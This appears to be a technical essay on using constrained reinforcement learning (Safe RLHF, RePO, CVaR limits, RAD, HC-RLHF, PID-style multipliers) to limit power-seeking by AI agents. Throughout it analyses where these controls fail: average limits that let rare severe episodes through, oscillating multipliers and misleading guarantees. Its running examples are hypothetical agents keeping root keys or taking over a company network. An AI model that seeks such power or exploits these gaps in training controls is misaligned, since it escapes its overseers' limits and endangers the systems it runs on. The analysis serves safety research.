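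Where the model was already safe on average, Safe RLHF did not make it safer. This is how the algorithm should behave, because the multiplier rises only when the average cost exceeds the limit. In the last steps of training, about a third of the 128 answers in each batch were still unsafe under Safe RLHF, compared with a few under RePO.

RePO replaces the cost of each answer with its positive part, max(C, 0), before taking the average. The objective becomes

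E[R] − λ·E[max(C, 0)] − β·KL

In the two-answer example, the harmless answer now counts as 0 instead of −10, so the average is +2.5 and the model is over the limit. An average of nonnegative numbers is zero only if they are all zero. Peng and colleagues use this to prove that, if λ can rise without bound, their objective is equivalent to requiring a cost of zero or less for every answer. Pandit and colleagues' penalty also counts only a positive part, but it takes the average first, so harmless answers can still offset harmful ones if costs can be negative.

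The change to PPO is small. After the cost model scores a batch, the algorithm separates the safe answers from the unsafe ones. It trains on the safe answers for reward alone. On the unsafe answers, it weighs reward against cost, as Safe RLHF does for every answer. It sorts by cost rather than cost advantage because the advantage only indicates whether an answer was worse than usual, and a harmful model's answer can be better than usual and still be unsafe.

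Peng and colleagues compared the methods on two starting models:

| Model | Average cost | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4o | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% | |
| with Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% | −0.71 |
| with RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% | +1.01 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% | |
| with Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% | −1.20 |
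| with RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% | +0.16 |

RePO did better on every measure. The Safe RLHF rows also show that a model can meet a limit on average cost and still give unsafe answers. Both models' average costs ended far below the budget of zero, but the cost model still rated 9% of one model's answers and 23% of the other's as unsafe. Llama's average may have ended so low partly because Peng and colleagues did not let the multiplier fall below 1, which kept the penalty on cost in place even after the model had met the limit.

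The results are weaker evidence about the positive part itself, because the published settings for the two methods also differ in other ways. Peng and colleagues describe the positive part as the main difference between RePO and Safe RLHF, and treat the comparison as a test of that one change. For Llama, however, RePO's learning rate was two and a half times Safe RLHF's. RePO also multiplied the reward loss by 0.05 and left the cost loss at full size, while Peng and colleagues list no such scaling for Safe RLHF. That scaling alone would put much more weight on safety. For Alpaca-7B, they compared RePO with a model that the Safe RLHF team had trained and released.

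The cost model used in the table also supplied the training signal. GPT-4o judged answers to a largely different set of prompts and labeled far more of them unsafe, including 28% and 31% of those from the RePO models. It ranked the two methods in the same order, which supports the claim that RePO is an improvement. But even the cost model assigned a positive cost to 4% and 9% of the RePO models' answers. If a power cost were still positive in 4% of episodes, ten million episodes a day would include 400,000 violations.

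### A penalty that can only rise

An ordinary multiplier falls when the average cost is below the budget. RePO's multiplier, λ, cannot fall, because its budget is zero and the average of max(C, 0) is never negative. At each step, the algorithm adds a small multiple of that average to λ.

Peng and colleagues accept this. They write that their λ is a penalty that never decreases, not a Lagrange multiplier. The usual theory behind the Lagrangian method requires a policy that stays strictly under the budget, and no such policy exists here. They also argue that the exact value of λ stops mattering once every answer is safe.

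Li and colleagues note that a language model gives every possible token a probability above zero. The true average of max(C, 0) therefore stays above zero, and λ would keep growing throughout training. Peng and colleagues start λ at 1 and prevent this unending growth by capping it at 15 for Alpaca-7B and at 80 for Llama.

Once λ reaches the cap, RePO trains with a fixed penalty. In the Alpaca-7B run, λ grew by a tenth of the average positive cost at each step. The starting model's average cost was 6.24. If the average positive cost had stayed at least that high, λ would have reached the cap within 23 steps. λ must have grown more slowly as the model improved, but it could not decrease.

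A capped λ again sets a finite penalty, which the policy will incur if the reward is high enough. In the Alpaca-7B run, the algorithm also multiplied the reward loss by 0.1, so a λ of 15 made each point of positive cost offset roughly 150 points of reward. A penalty this large would deter most violations, but the equivalence with a limit on every answer holds only if λ has no cap.

False alarms can also raise λ. With a yes-or-no cost and the step size RePO uses for Alpaca-7B, a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, like that of SysAdmin's AI judge, would add 0.0004 to λ at each step, or 4 over 10,000 steps, even if the agent never took excess power. Under the same conditions, an ordinary multiplier with a budget above 0.4% would decrease.

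If RePO used a budget above zero, its λ could fall when the agent did well, and harmless episodes still could not offset harmful ones. With a budget of 0.05 on the positive part of the cost, at most one in 200 episodes could cost 10, compared with one in three under Safe RLHF's signed costs with a budget of zero and ordinary episodes scoring −5. The change to RePO would be a large improvement, but the budget would still limit an average, and the bound b/m would still apply.

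RePO's central change would have no effect on a cost that counts only excess power, because such a cost is never negative and max(C, 0) equals C. The limit on average cost would still allow a certain number of severe episodes.

Other researchers have changed the limit. Entesari and Fazlyab limit the share of safety examples on which a model gets much worse, and Chittepu and colleagues list successors to Safe RLHF that constrain the whole distribution of costs or require a high-confidence guarantee. For a yes-or-no power cost, limiting the share of violations is the same as limiting the average, so such a change helps only if the cost also measures severity.

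### When the average is the right quantity

For many harms, a developer should limit the average. The courier firm's emissions are an example. A kilogram of carbon dioxide does the same damage whichever van emits it, so total damage depends only on the average per delivery and the number of deliveries. A limit on emissions from each delivery would rule out vans, even where a van was far more useful than a bicycle and the firm used bicycles for most parcels.

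The same reasoning applies to some kinds of excess power. Suppose an agent sometimes reserves more computing time than it needs. If there is spare capacity, ten wasted minutes in each of 1,000 episodes cost the operator as much as 10,000 wasted minutes in one. Such harms are mild and frequent, so training can measure their average accurately, and they add up, so the average determines the total. The policy uses its allowance where the reward is highest, which is an advantage for harms of this kind.

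Pandit and colleagues also have a practical reason for limiting the average. Enforcing a limit on every sample would mean controlling the worst answer in the whole space of possible answers, which they expect to be "brittle". A single strange answer or error in the cost model could then dominate training. This objection applies less to RePO, which averages the positive costs of the answers it samples instead of searching for the worst one, but it still applies to any developer who wants a guarantee that holds in every episode.

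The harm from root access to a critical system does not add up across episodes in this way. An agent with root access may be able to create more accounts, switch off logging or reach other machines, so the first such episode can do more harm than the next hundred. A thousand episodes in which the agent gave back its permissions do not make up for it. A developer could keep an average limit for minor excesses and set a separate limit for severe ones, but that limit would have to be extremely low. At ten million episodes a day, keeping severe episodes to fewer than one a year requires a rate below about 3 in 10 billion. At that rate, a training run of 50,000 episodes would have roughly a 1 in 70,000 chance of containing a severe episode for the multiplier to respond to.

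## Limits on the worst episodes

A developer who worries mainly about severe episodes can limit the average cost of the worst episodes alone. The training method can stay almost the same. The hard parts are choosing how many episodes count as the worst and sampling enough of them.

### Conditional value at risk

For the worst fraction ε of episodes, *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* writes this average, the CVaR, as

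CVaR_ε(C) = (1/ε)·∫ Q(u) du, for u from 1 − ε to 1

where Q(u) is the cost that a share u of episodes do not exceed. The constraint E[C] ≤ b becomes CVaR_ε(C) ≤ b. Very harmless episodes fall outside the worst fraction, so they no longer offset harmful ones.

Suppose an agent takes over a company's network, at a cost of 100, in one episode per thousand, and every other episode costs nothing:

| Episodes that count | Their average cost | Episodes needed to have ten that count |
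|---|---|---|
| All | 0.1 | 10 |
| Worst 10% | 1 | 100 |
| Worst 1% | 10 | 1,000 |
| Worst 0.1% | 100 | 10,000 |

If one episode in a thousand contains a takeover, the worst 10% are 100 episodes, and in 99 of them the agent did nothing wrong. An average over the worst episodes shows the full severity of the takeover only if it covers no more than the worst 0.1%, which is how often the takeover occurs.

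If costs are never negative and at most a fraction ε of episodes have any cost, CVaR_ε (the average cost of the worst fraction ε of episodes) equals the overall average cost divided by ε. A CVaR_ε limit of b is then the same constraint as an average limit of ε·b. Human reviewers of the SysAdmin test confirmed power-seeking in about 1.4% of tasks. At that rate, limiting the worst 10% of episodes has the same effect as dividing the average budget by ten.

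Limits on the average and on the tail have different effects when small excesses are common. Suppose the agent also leaves behind one unneeded permission, at a cost of 1, in 30% of episodes. The average cost is now 0.4. Eliminating the takeovers would lower it only to 0.3, but would lower the average over the worst 0.1% of episodes from 100 to 1. A tail limit of 1 at that fraction would allow the stray permissions but at most one takeover in 100,000 episodes. To guarantee the same maximum takeover rate, an average limit would also have to forbid nearly all the stray permissions.

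Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, use an equivalent formula that suits gradient training. Written for costs, it is

CVaR_ε(C) = min over η of [η + E[max(C − η, 0)]/ε]

The best threshold η is the cost at which the worst fraction ε of episodes begins. PPO-Lagrangian could therefore enforce a tail limit by replacing each episode's cost C with η + max(C − η, 0)/ε and learning η along with the policy. In the takeover example, η is zero, so at ε = 0.1% each takeover has a training cost of 100,000 and every other episode has a training cost of zero.

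This makes training very noisy. If one episode in a thousand contains a takeover, a batch of 128 has a 12% chance of including one, so most updates would contain no information about the tail, and the rest would contain an enormous penalty. The rate is also hard to measure, because estimating it to within about 20% takes roughly 100 takeovers, or 100,000 episodes. If takeovers happen once in a million episodes, the same estimate takes 100 million.

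Liu and colleagues trained a single model that accepts ε as an input, so that a user can choose after training how cautious it should be. They tested this on models from Pythia-70M to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found that feeding ε into the model's parameters controlled risk more reliably than stating it in the prompt. Their method and its predecessor, Risk-Averse RLHF, maximise the average reward of the worst responses minus the KL penalty, with no separate cost or budget.

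Their objective also averages the worst fraction of responses to each prompt, then averages the results over prompts. This would miss concentrated failures like those Jones and colleagues found, where a few queries account for much of the risk. If an agent takes over the network every time under one system prompt in a thousand, and never under the others, the tail average is 100 for that prompt and zero for the rest. Averaged over all prompts, it is 0.1, the same as the ordinary mean. To catch this case, a developer would have to pool episodes from all prompts before selecting the worst.

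### Comparing whole distributions

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the policy's whole cost distribution with the reference policy's instead of relying on one statistic. Its method, RAD (Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance), in effect sorts both policies' answers by cost and compares them rank by rank. If the new policy's cost is no higher at any rank, its costs exceed any given threshold no more often than the reference policy's do. Statisticians call this first-order stochastic dominance.

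A policy may improve at some ranks and get worse at others, so RAD relaxes the requirement. It adds up the improvements and asks for a minimum total κ:

∫ w(u)·max(Q_ref(u) − Q_π(u), 0) du ≥ κ, for u from 0 to 1

Q_ref and Q_π are the sorted costs of the two policies, and the weight w(u) sets how much each rank counts. A weight of 1 everywhere treats all ranks alike. A weight of 10 on the worst tenth and zero elsewhere corresponds to CVaR at 10%. Other weightings increase smoothly towards the worst answers. A Lagrange multiplier enforces the constraint and rises while the total improvement is below κ.

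In the experiments, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B three times with each weighting and set κ to 10. They gave Safe RLHF a matching average limit of −10, since the reference policy's average cost was about zero. The cost model used in training judged which answers were safe. GPT-4o-mini compared answers to prompts from HarmBench, a public set of adversarial requests that played no part in training:

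| Method | Weight on the very worst answers | Safe answers | Less harmful than Safe RLHF | More harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 1 | 93% | | |
| RAD, uniform | 1 | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| RAD, linear | 2 | 94% | 34.2% | 28.9% |
| RAD, power | 3 | 96% | 30.4% | 20.7% |
| RAD, exponential | 3.2 | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% |
| RAD, CVaR | 10 | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |

Extra weight on the worst answers seems to have helped, since uniform weighting did no better than Safe RLHF. However, the HarmBench results varied a lot between runs, and only the power and exponential versions led by clearly more than this variation. The CVaR version was also less helpful than Safe RLHF according to the reward model, while the power and exponential versions were about as helpful. RAD used a different policy-gradient method from Safe RLHF's PPO, which may explain some of the difference between them.

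None of these versions would do much about a very rare event. The largest weight is 10, so the one-in-a-thousand takeover would raise the weighted cost by at most 1, compared with 0.1 for the plain average.

A more basic problem is that RAD's constraint counts only improvements. Suppose the reference agent leaves behind an unneeded permission, at a cost of 1, in 20% of episodes. A new policy never does this, but takes over the network, at a cost of 100, in 3% of episodes. When episodes are sorted by cost, the new policy is better by 1 between the 80th and 97th percentiles, for a total improvement of 0.17, which would be the same if takeovers were even more costly. The new policy therefore passes if κ is 0.15, even though average cost has risen from 0.2 to 3 and the average over the worst 10% of episodes has risen from 1 to 30.

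The problem remains with CVaR weights, which credit this policy with an improvement of 0.7, out of a possible 1, for the ranks between the 90th and 97th percentiles and still do not penalize it for the takeovers.

Chittepu and colleagues show that the change in average cost is the sum of the improvements minus the sum of the deteriorations. Any policy that lowers average cost by κ therefore meets the unweighted constraint, but a policy can meet the constraint without lowering average cost at all. In theory, then, uniform RAD is looser than the average limit it replaces. The researchers state that their guarantee of lower tail risk holds only if the deteriorations vanish, and that in practice these usually approach zero by the end of training.

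Their measurements partly support this. They compared the trained models using improvements minus deteriorations, which would expose a worse tail. On this measure, the CVaR version had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF but a lower cost in the worst 10%, as a tail limit should produce. But the scores came from the same cost model used in training. A developer could close the loophole by constraining the net figure or by adding a limit on deteriorations.

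RAD has the practical advantage that it can work with a cost model that has no meaningful zero, because only differences from the reference policy matter. But a relative limit can achieve little with a power cost, because such a cost is never negative. The total improvement under uniform weights therefore can't exceed the reference policy's average cost, and an agent that rarely takes excess power has almost nothing to improve.

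### High confidence about the average

Training can also produce a model that meets its limit by luck, on the particular answers that it happened to sample. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a statistical test to guard against this. Their method, HC-RLHF, first sets aside some prompts. It trains on the others under a deliberately pessimistic limit:

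average cost + K·(standard deviation of cost) ≤ τ

The trained model then answers the prompts the researchers set aside, and a t-test gives an upper bound on its true average cost. The bound is the sample average plus t·s/√m, where s is the sample standard deviation, m is the number of answers and t depends on the confidence required. If the bound is within the limit, HC-RLHF releases the model. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution. The researchers prove that the chance of releasing a model whose average cost is over the limit is at most δ, which the developer chooses.

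The guarantee covers only the average cost and doesn't limit the worst episodes. With 4,000 test episodes and δ at 10%, an agent that takes over the network once per thousand episodes would typically get an upper bound of about 0.16. If the budget is 0.2, the agent correctly passes, because its true average is 0.1.

Rare events also undermine the guarantee. The proof assumes that the sample average follows a normal distribution, which is a poor approximation when nearly all the cost comes from a few episodes. Suppose the budget is 0.005 and the agent takes over the network once in 10,000 episodes, which makes the true average cost 0.01, twice the budget. A test of 4,000 episodes has a 67% chance of containing no takeover. The sample average and standard deviation are then both zero, and the agent passes. The chance of releasing an unsafe model is at least 67%, when the guarantee was supposed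 to limit it to 10%.

Chittepu and colleagues mention Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative that requires a known range of costs but not a normal distribution. With costs between 0 and 100 and 4,000 episodes, the inequality adds a margin of 1.7 to the sample average, which is hundreds of times the budget. Reducing that margin to 0.005 would take about 460 million episodes. A developer who only wants to know how often takeovers happen can count them, which takes far fewer episodes. If about 30,000 episodes contain no takeovers, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000.

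The pessimistic limit used in training may do more to limit the tail than the certified test does. With 128 answers per batch and 4,000 test answers, the researchers' formula gives a K of about 0.5. The takeover example has an average cost of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 3.2, so the left side of the constraint comes to about 1.7, a heavier penalty than CVaR at 10% would impose. But standard deviation also rises when some answers are unusually harmless, so the constraint can penalise a policy for those answers too.

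In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, HC-RLHF never released a model that broke the average limit. Its true failure rate could still be nearly 10%, which is the failure rate the researchers had allowed (δ). When they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model once at each of five limits, HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF met the limits of 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12. GPT-4 judged HC-RLHF less harmful than Safe RLHF on 46 of 100 prompts and more harmful on 29.

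The cost model is a weak point in these results. The researchers trained it on harmlessness rankings alone, without the safety labels that set the zero point in Safe RLHF, so high confidence that average cost is below zero does not correspond to any fixed level of actual harm. The guarantee also depends on people sending the same mix of prompts after release.

### Limits within an episode

Other methods act while an episode is still in progress. Sauté RL, a method for simulated control tasks, adds the agent's remaining cost budget to the state it observes and replaces the task reward with a penalty when the budget runs out. The agent can then become more careful once it has used most of the budget. Under an ordinary average limit, it has no record of the cost it has already incurred.

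Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, applied this to language models without retraining them. Their system, InferenceGuard, samples several continuations of a partial answer, scores each for reward and remaining budget, and extends the best ones. In theory, the penalty for running out of budget is infinite, so the best policy stays within budget with probability one if some policy can avoid the penalty. In practice, the penalty is a large number, a learned network predicts whether the budget will last, and the search can only choose among the continuations it has sampled. InferenceGuard kept 91.04% of answers within budget with Alpaca-7B and all of them with Beaver-v3, which had already been trained with Safe RLHF.

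Tracking the remaining budget suits an agent that accumulates access over many steps, and excess power is never negative, as the method requires of costs. Tracking helps less with a single severe action. InferenceGuard can discard a bad continuation before anyone reads it, but an agent can't always undo a command it has already run, so the software would have to score each command before running it.

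State-wise methods use a separate multiplier on cost for each state instead of one for all states. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* argues that a single multiplier makes an agent too cautious in states with little danger and still unsafe in states with a lot. It trains a network to output a multiplier for each state. In a simulated obstacle course, the multipliers around obstacles rose with the agent's speed, since a faster agent needs more room to brake. For a power cost, such a network could in principle penalise acquiring a key to a critical server more than a key to a test machine, without anyone listing the kinds of task in advance. But networks generalise imperfectly, and a high multiplier in one state can also raise the multipliers for safe states that resemble it. The published results report average cost per episode, so they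 do not show whether the worst episodes improved.

### When simulated robots could control the tail

The most direct test of tail limits used simulated robots. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, trained agents in Safety-Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks, with a cost budget of 25 per episode of up to 1,000 steps. They then ran each trained policy for 100 episodes and averaged the cost of the ten worst. They call a policy tail-safe if this average is also at most 25.

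They began with five standard algorithms that limit average cost, on three navigation tasks in which a robot has to reach goals or press buttons among hazards:

| Task | Algorithm | Reward | Average cost | Worst 10% | Worst 10% relative to budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 4.4 times |
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 4.6 times |
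| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 5.4 times |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 5.6 times |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 9.2 times |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 14.0 times |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 18.2 times |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 9.8 times |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 14.1 times |

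No algorithm was tail-safe in any of the nine rows. The paper's title fits only one row, in which CPO met the average limit but earned little reward. In the other eight, the algorithms failed to enforce even the average limit they were built for, so their bad tails are unsurprising.

The researchers then tried four stricter kinds of constraint on navigation, in 38 training runs. The first maximised reward only in states from which a learned model predicted that the agent could stay safe. The second used the running budget from Sauté RL. The third updated the multiplier using either the highest cost among the last ten episodes or their average cost plus a multiple of the standard deviation. The fourth learned the distribution of future cost for each state and action, and penalised its upper end.

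All four methods failed in the same way. As the penalty on cost grew, reward fell towards zero, but the worst 10% of episodes on PointGoal1 still had a cost above about 130. On PointButton1, that cost stayed between 200 and 420 under both kinds of constraint. The researchers suggest that the hazards lie where the robot has to go, so penalizing the danger also penalizes the task. They ran each configuration only once, but bad luck is unlikely to explain the same failure across such different methods.

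Results were much better on four locomotion tasks, in which a simulated body has to move quickly and incurs a cost of 1 for every step above a speed limit. Tetteh and Fleming compared standard methods with their own OQ-SAC, which penalises the upper end of predicted cost and explores actions that might be both safe and rewarding:

| Task | PPO-Lagrangian: reward | PPO-Lagrangian: worst 10% | OQ-SAC: reward | OQ-SAC: worst 10% |
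|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,146 | 581 | 2,868 | 0 |
| Hopper | 517 | 18 | 877 | 1.0 |
| Ant | 171 | 15 | 2,656 | 0.9 |
| Walker2d | 551 | 54 | 1,617 | 10.7 |
| PointGoal2 | 5.5 | 297 | 4.6 | 358 |
| PointButton1 | 7.0 | 242 | 1.2 | 397 |
| CarButton1 | 4.0 | 419 | −0.7 | 468 |
| PointPush1 | 0.6 | 396 | −0.1 | 204 |

OQ-SAC was tail-safe in every run on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant, and in four of five on Walker2d. PPO-Lagrangian had at least one unsafe run on each locomotion task, even where its average across runs was below 25. No method was tail-safe on any of the four navigation tasks.

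The success did not depend on a special tail method. A version of OQ-SAC that penalised average predicted cost was also tail-safe on the two tasks where the researchers tried it. Some ordinary Lagrangian agents were too, in single runs, after the researchers lowered their average budget from 25 to 10 or 5. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which a tail limit on rare costs is the same as a stricter average limit. PointPush1 is close to that case, because nearly all of OQ-SAC's cost there came from one episode in ten. Its worst 10% of episodes had an average cost of 204, against about 20 across all episodes, and the most the worst 10% can average is ten times the overall average when costs are never negative.

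### Safe episodes that are frequent and rewarding

To explain the contrast, Tetteh and Fleming propose that a policy can control its tail when safe episodes are both frequent and rewarding. On HalfCheetah, all of OQ-SAC's 200 test episodes were safe, with a median reward of 2,931. On PointGoal2, safe episodes earned almost nothing. On PointButton1, some safe episodes earned a high reward, but only 7% of episodes were safe.

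Half of this explanation is nearly true by definition, since a policy with few safe episodes can't have a safe tail. The informative half is how much reward a policy has to give up to be safe. HalfCheetah can run just below the speed limit and lose little reward. OQ-SAC did this and earned 91% of PPO-Lagrangian's reward with no violations. A robot that has to cross a field of hazards may not be able to stay safe without losing much more.

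Tetteh and Fleming also varied the number of hazards in PointGoal1. With one hazard, 90% of episodes were safe, and these had as much reward as the others. Yet the worst 10% still had a cost of 40.9, so having many safe episodes with equal reward was not enough to keep the worst ones safe. With two hazards, 94% were safe, but the worst 10% had a cost of 116.2. These were single runs at one fixed multiplier, and a higher multiplier might have made the one-hazard policy safe. Tetteh and Fleming describe the pattern as an association. They note that every success was in locomotion and every failure in navigation, so some other difference between the two kinds of task could explain it.

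If the explanation carries over to language-model agents, developers should be able to control a power cost in the worst 10% of episodes when agents can do their tasks well without extra access. This is an inference from simulated robots. If a takeover occurs in one of every thousand episodes, an evaluation of 100 episodes would miss it about 90% of the time.

Some agent tasks resemble running below a speed limit. In Yang and colleagues' test, low-privilege tools could do every job, and an agent that kept trying them lost only time. If the cost counts only excess power, all tasks should be like this, since by definition none needs the excess. But that requires an accurate cost model of what each task needs. If the model wrongly counts a necessary login as excess, every successful episode has a cost, and a stricter limit trains the agent to give up. The robots kept incurring costs after their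 reward had collapsed, but an agent that gives up would probably take little access, so even its worst episodes would be safe, though it would do no useful work.

Before training, a developer could check whether safe and rewarding episodes are common by disabling all the access that the cost model counts as excess and running the reference policy. If the agent's task completion rate falls only from 85% to 80%, such episodes are plentiful and a strict limit has a good chance of working. If it falls to 20%, either the tasks need that access or the agent hasn't yet learned to work without it.

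## Oscillation of the multiplier during training

Training with PPO-Lagrangian may never settle on a policy that works well within a limit on power, even if such a policy exists. The algorithm adjusts the policy and the multiplier λ together, and each lags behind changes in the other.

Suppose training starts with a low λ. Excess access earns reward and incurs little penalty, so the policy takes more of it and the average cost rises above the budget. λ rises in response, but only a little at each step, and the policy needs further steps to adjust. By the time the cost is back at the budget, λ has accumulated many steps of violations and is too high. The policy then takes less access than the budget allows, and λ falls until the reward from excess access again outweighs the penalty.

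λ peaks about a quarter of a cycle after the cost does, because it keeps rising for as long as the cost is over budget. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised this delay from control engineering, where it is typical of a badly tuned controller that responds only to accumulated error. They trained simulated robots with PPO and the usual multiplier update, and saw the cost oscillate or overshoot in most of their tasks.

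### Why the cycle can grow

Li and colleagues explain the problem with a very simple model. Let x be the policy's average cost minus the budget, and let y be λ minus its correct value. With signs arranged as in PPO-Lagrangian, each step is

x(t+1) = x(t) − ασ·y(t)

y(t+1) = y(t) + ασ·x(t)

where α is the step size and σ is the strength of the link between the two variables. Squaring both lines and adding them shows that x² + y² grows by a factor of 1 + α²σ². Each step therefore multiplies the distance from the solution by √(1 + α²σ²), which is always more than 1. If ασ is 0.1, the distance grows by 0.5% per step, so it is 1.6 times its starting value after 100 steps and 145 times after 1,000. In real training, λ can't fall below zero and the cost usually has limits too, so the growth would end in a steady cycle.

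In these equations, the cycle grows because λ responds to the cost of the policy before its latest update. If λ responded to the updated policy's cost instead, the cycle would keep roughly the same size. Safe RLHF's published formulas use the earlier policy's cost, while the general framework that Li and colleagues propose uses the updated policy's cost.

### How the KL penalty damps the cycle

The KL penalty works like friction. Near the constrained solution, it pulls the policy back with a strength of β, the KL coefficient. With η as the policy's step size, α as the multiplier's and a link strength of 1, the model becomes

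x(t+1) = x(t) − η·(β·x(t) + y(t))

y(t+1) = y(t) + α·x(t)

As long as the variables still circle the solution, each step multiplies the distance by √(1 − η(β − α)) on average. The spiral shrinks only if α, the multiplier's step size, is less than β. With β at 0.1 and η at 1, the results are:

| Multiplier's step size α | Change in distance per step | Distance after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −2.5% | 8% of the starting value |
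| 0.1 | none | unchanged |
| 0.2 | +4.9% | 117 times the starting value |

Older cost data make the condition stricter. If λ is updated from costs that are n steps old on average, and the policy's steps are small, α has to be below about β/n. Safe RLHF estimates cost with a moving average. If the newest batch had a weight of 0.1 in that average, the costs used to update λ would be about ten steps old on average, and α would have to be below about β/10. With no delay, the spiral shrinks for any reasonably small α.

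The condition also depends on how strongly the policy's cost responds to λ, which the model sets to 1. Li and colleagues analyse a natural policy gradient, an idealised update that PPO approximates. For that update, the strength of the response is the variance of cost across episodes, and the condition becomes

α·Var(C) < β

A yes-or-no power cost that applies to 0.5% of episodes has a variance of 0.005. With β at 0.1, any α below 20 would be stable. A takeover with a cost of 100 that occurs in one episode per thousand gives a variance of 10, so α would have to be below 0.01 for stability. Scoring severe episodes in proportion to their harm makes average limits more protective, but it also makes this oscillation much more likely.

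Li and colleagues' toy example fits the formula. A policy chooses between two answers, and the constraint lets it give the more rewarding one at most 30% of the time. The variance is 0.21, β is 0.05 and both step sizes are 0.6, so α·Var(C) is 0.126, well above β. Ordinary updates diverge in their experiment, and the formula gives a distance from the solution that grows by about 2% per step near the solution. If λ were updated using the new policy's cost, the distance would shrink by 1.5% per step with the same step sizes.

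### Safe RLHF's logarithmic rule

Safe RLHF updates the multiplier λ by adding α·λ·J_C to its logarithm, where J_C is the estimated average cost minus the budget. For small changes, this lowers 1/λ by about α·J_C per step. Suppose λ has decayed to 0.01 while costs were under budget, and the policy then starts to exceed the budget, with α·J_C at 0.2. Returning λ to 1 means lowering 1/λ from 100 to 1, which takes about 495 steps. The plain rule, which adds α·J_C directly to λ, takes 5 steps.

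A power cost would make recovery even slower. The highest multiplier learning rate Dai and colleagues used was 0.04. With a yes-or-no cost, J_C can't exceed 1, so even if the agent took excess power in every episode, recovery from a multiplier of 0.01 would take about 2,500 steps at that rate. If it took excess power in 5.5% of episodes against a budget of 0.5%, recovery would take about 50,000 steps.

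The rule has the opposite problem when λ is high. Starting from λ = 1 with α·J_C still at 0.2, λ reaches 6.3 after five steps and about 1,750 after seven, compared with 2.4 after seven steps under the plain rule. At 1,750, reward has almost no influence on the policy. If the average cost then fell slightly below the budget, with α·J_C at −0.01, a single step would cut λ to about 0.00004. This would effectively turn the constraint off for more than 100,000 steps, even if α·J_C returned to 0.2.

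The published rule and settings include no upper limit on λ. A cap in the training software would prevent the explosion and subsequent crash, but it would not speed up recovery from a low value. Dai and colleagues probably avoided the problem in their first round by using a learning rate of 0.01. With a cost five points over budget, α·J_C is then 0.05, so the policy has about 20 steps to respond before λ, starting at 1, grows out of control. They report that λ fell once the model met its cost limit.

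Ji and colleagues encountered instability when they extended the method to images, but they had trouble identifying its cause, so the instability is only weak evidence that λ was cycling.

### When power grabs are rare

Rare events add noise to these delays. If an agent grabs power in one episode per thousand, 60% of batches of 512 episodes contain no power grab. If the budget is also 0.1%, λ is already correct and should stay constant, but it drops a little after each batch without a power grab and jumps after a batch with two or more. Smaller batches make the pattern more extreme. With 32 episodes, 97% of batches contain no power grab, and a single power grab raises λ 30 times as much as a batch without one lowers it.

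A developer can reduce the noise by lowering α, but λ then responds more slowly to real changes. Suppose the developer wants λ to rise by 1 within 100 steps if the rate doubles to 0.2%. With the plain rule and batches of 512, this requires an α of 10. If the rate stays exactly at the budget, chance alone would typically move λ by about 0.14 over 100 steps. Getting the same response within 10 steps would require an α of 100, and chance would then move λ by about 0.44 in that time. These figures ignore the policy's reaction, which would pull λ back over time.

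Even small errors in λ matter when β is low. At a β of 0.1, the value used in Safe RLHF, lowering λ by 0.14 multiplies the odds of a power grab by 4 once the policy has adjusted, and lowering it by 0.44 multiplies them by about 80.

Using a moving average of the measured cost smooths sudden changes in the multiplier, but it also relies on older data, which lets the oscillation grow. Larger batches reduce noise without relying on older data, though halving the noise takes four times as many episodes.

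### Why a good average over training is not enough

Most guarantees for Lagrangian methods apply to an average over the whole run. For the plain rule, the reason is simple bookkeeping. Each step adds α times the excess cost to λ, and the floor at zero can only push λ higher. After T steps,

average excess cost ≤ (final λ − starting λ)/(α·T)

Suppose the multiplier λ rises from 1 to 3 over 10,000 steps with a step size α of 0.01. The cost averaged over all the policies in those steps is then at most 0.02 above the budget, even if every policy was either far too cautious or far over the limit. The courier firm likewise met its emissions limit only on average, by alternating one day of vans with three of bicycles.

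Developers normally deploy the last iterate, the policy from the final step. For the earlier agent, keeping a root key is worth 2 extra points of reward, and with β at 0.5 and a budget of 0.5% of episodes, the correct λ is 2.34. If λ alternates between 1.34 and 3.34, and the policy has time to adjust each time, the agent keeps the key in 3.6% of episodes when λ is low and 0.07% when it is high. The average equals the budget if λ is low for about 12% of the run. A run that stops at a random moment then has about a 12% chance of producing a deployed agent that keeps the key seven times as often as the budget allows.

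A developer could in principle deploy the average by storing policies from throughout the run and choosing one at random for each episode. This would meet the cost limit on average, but users would sometimes get a policy that takes power freely. Averaging the networks' parameters instead would produce a new policy, which might not meet the limit even on average.

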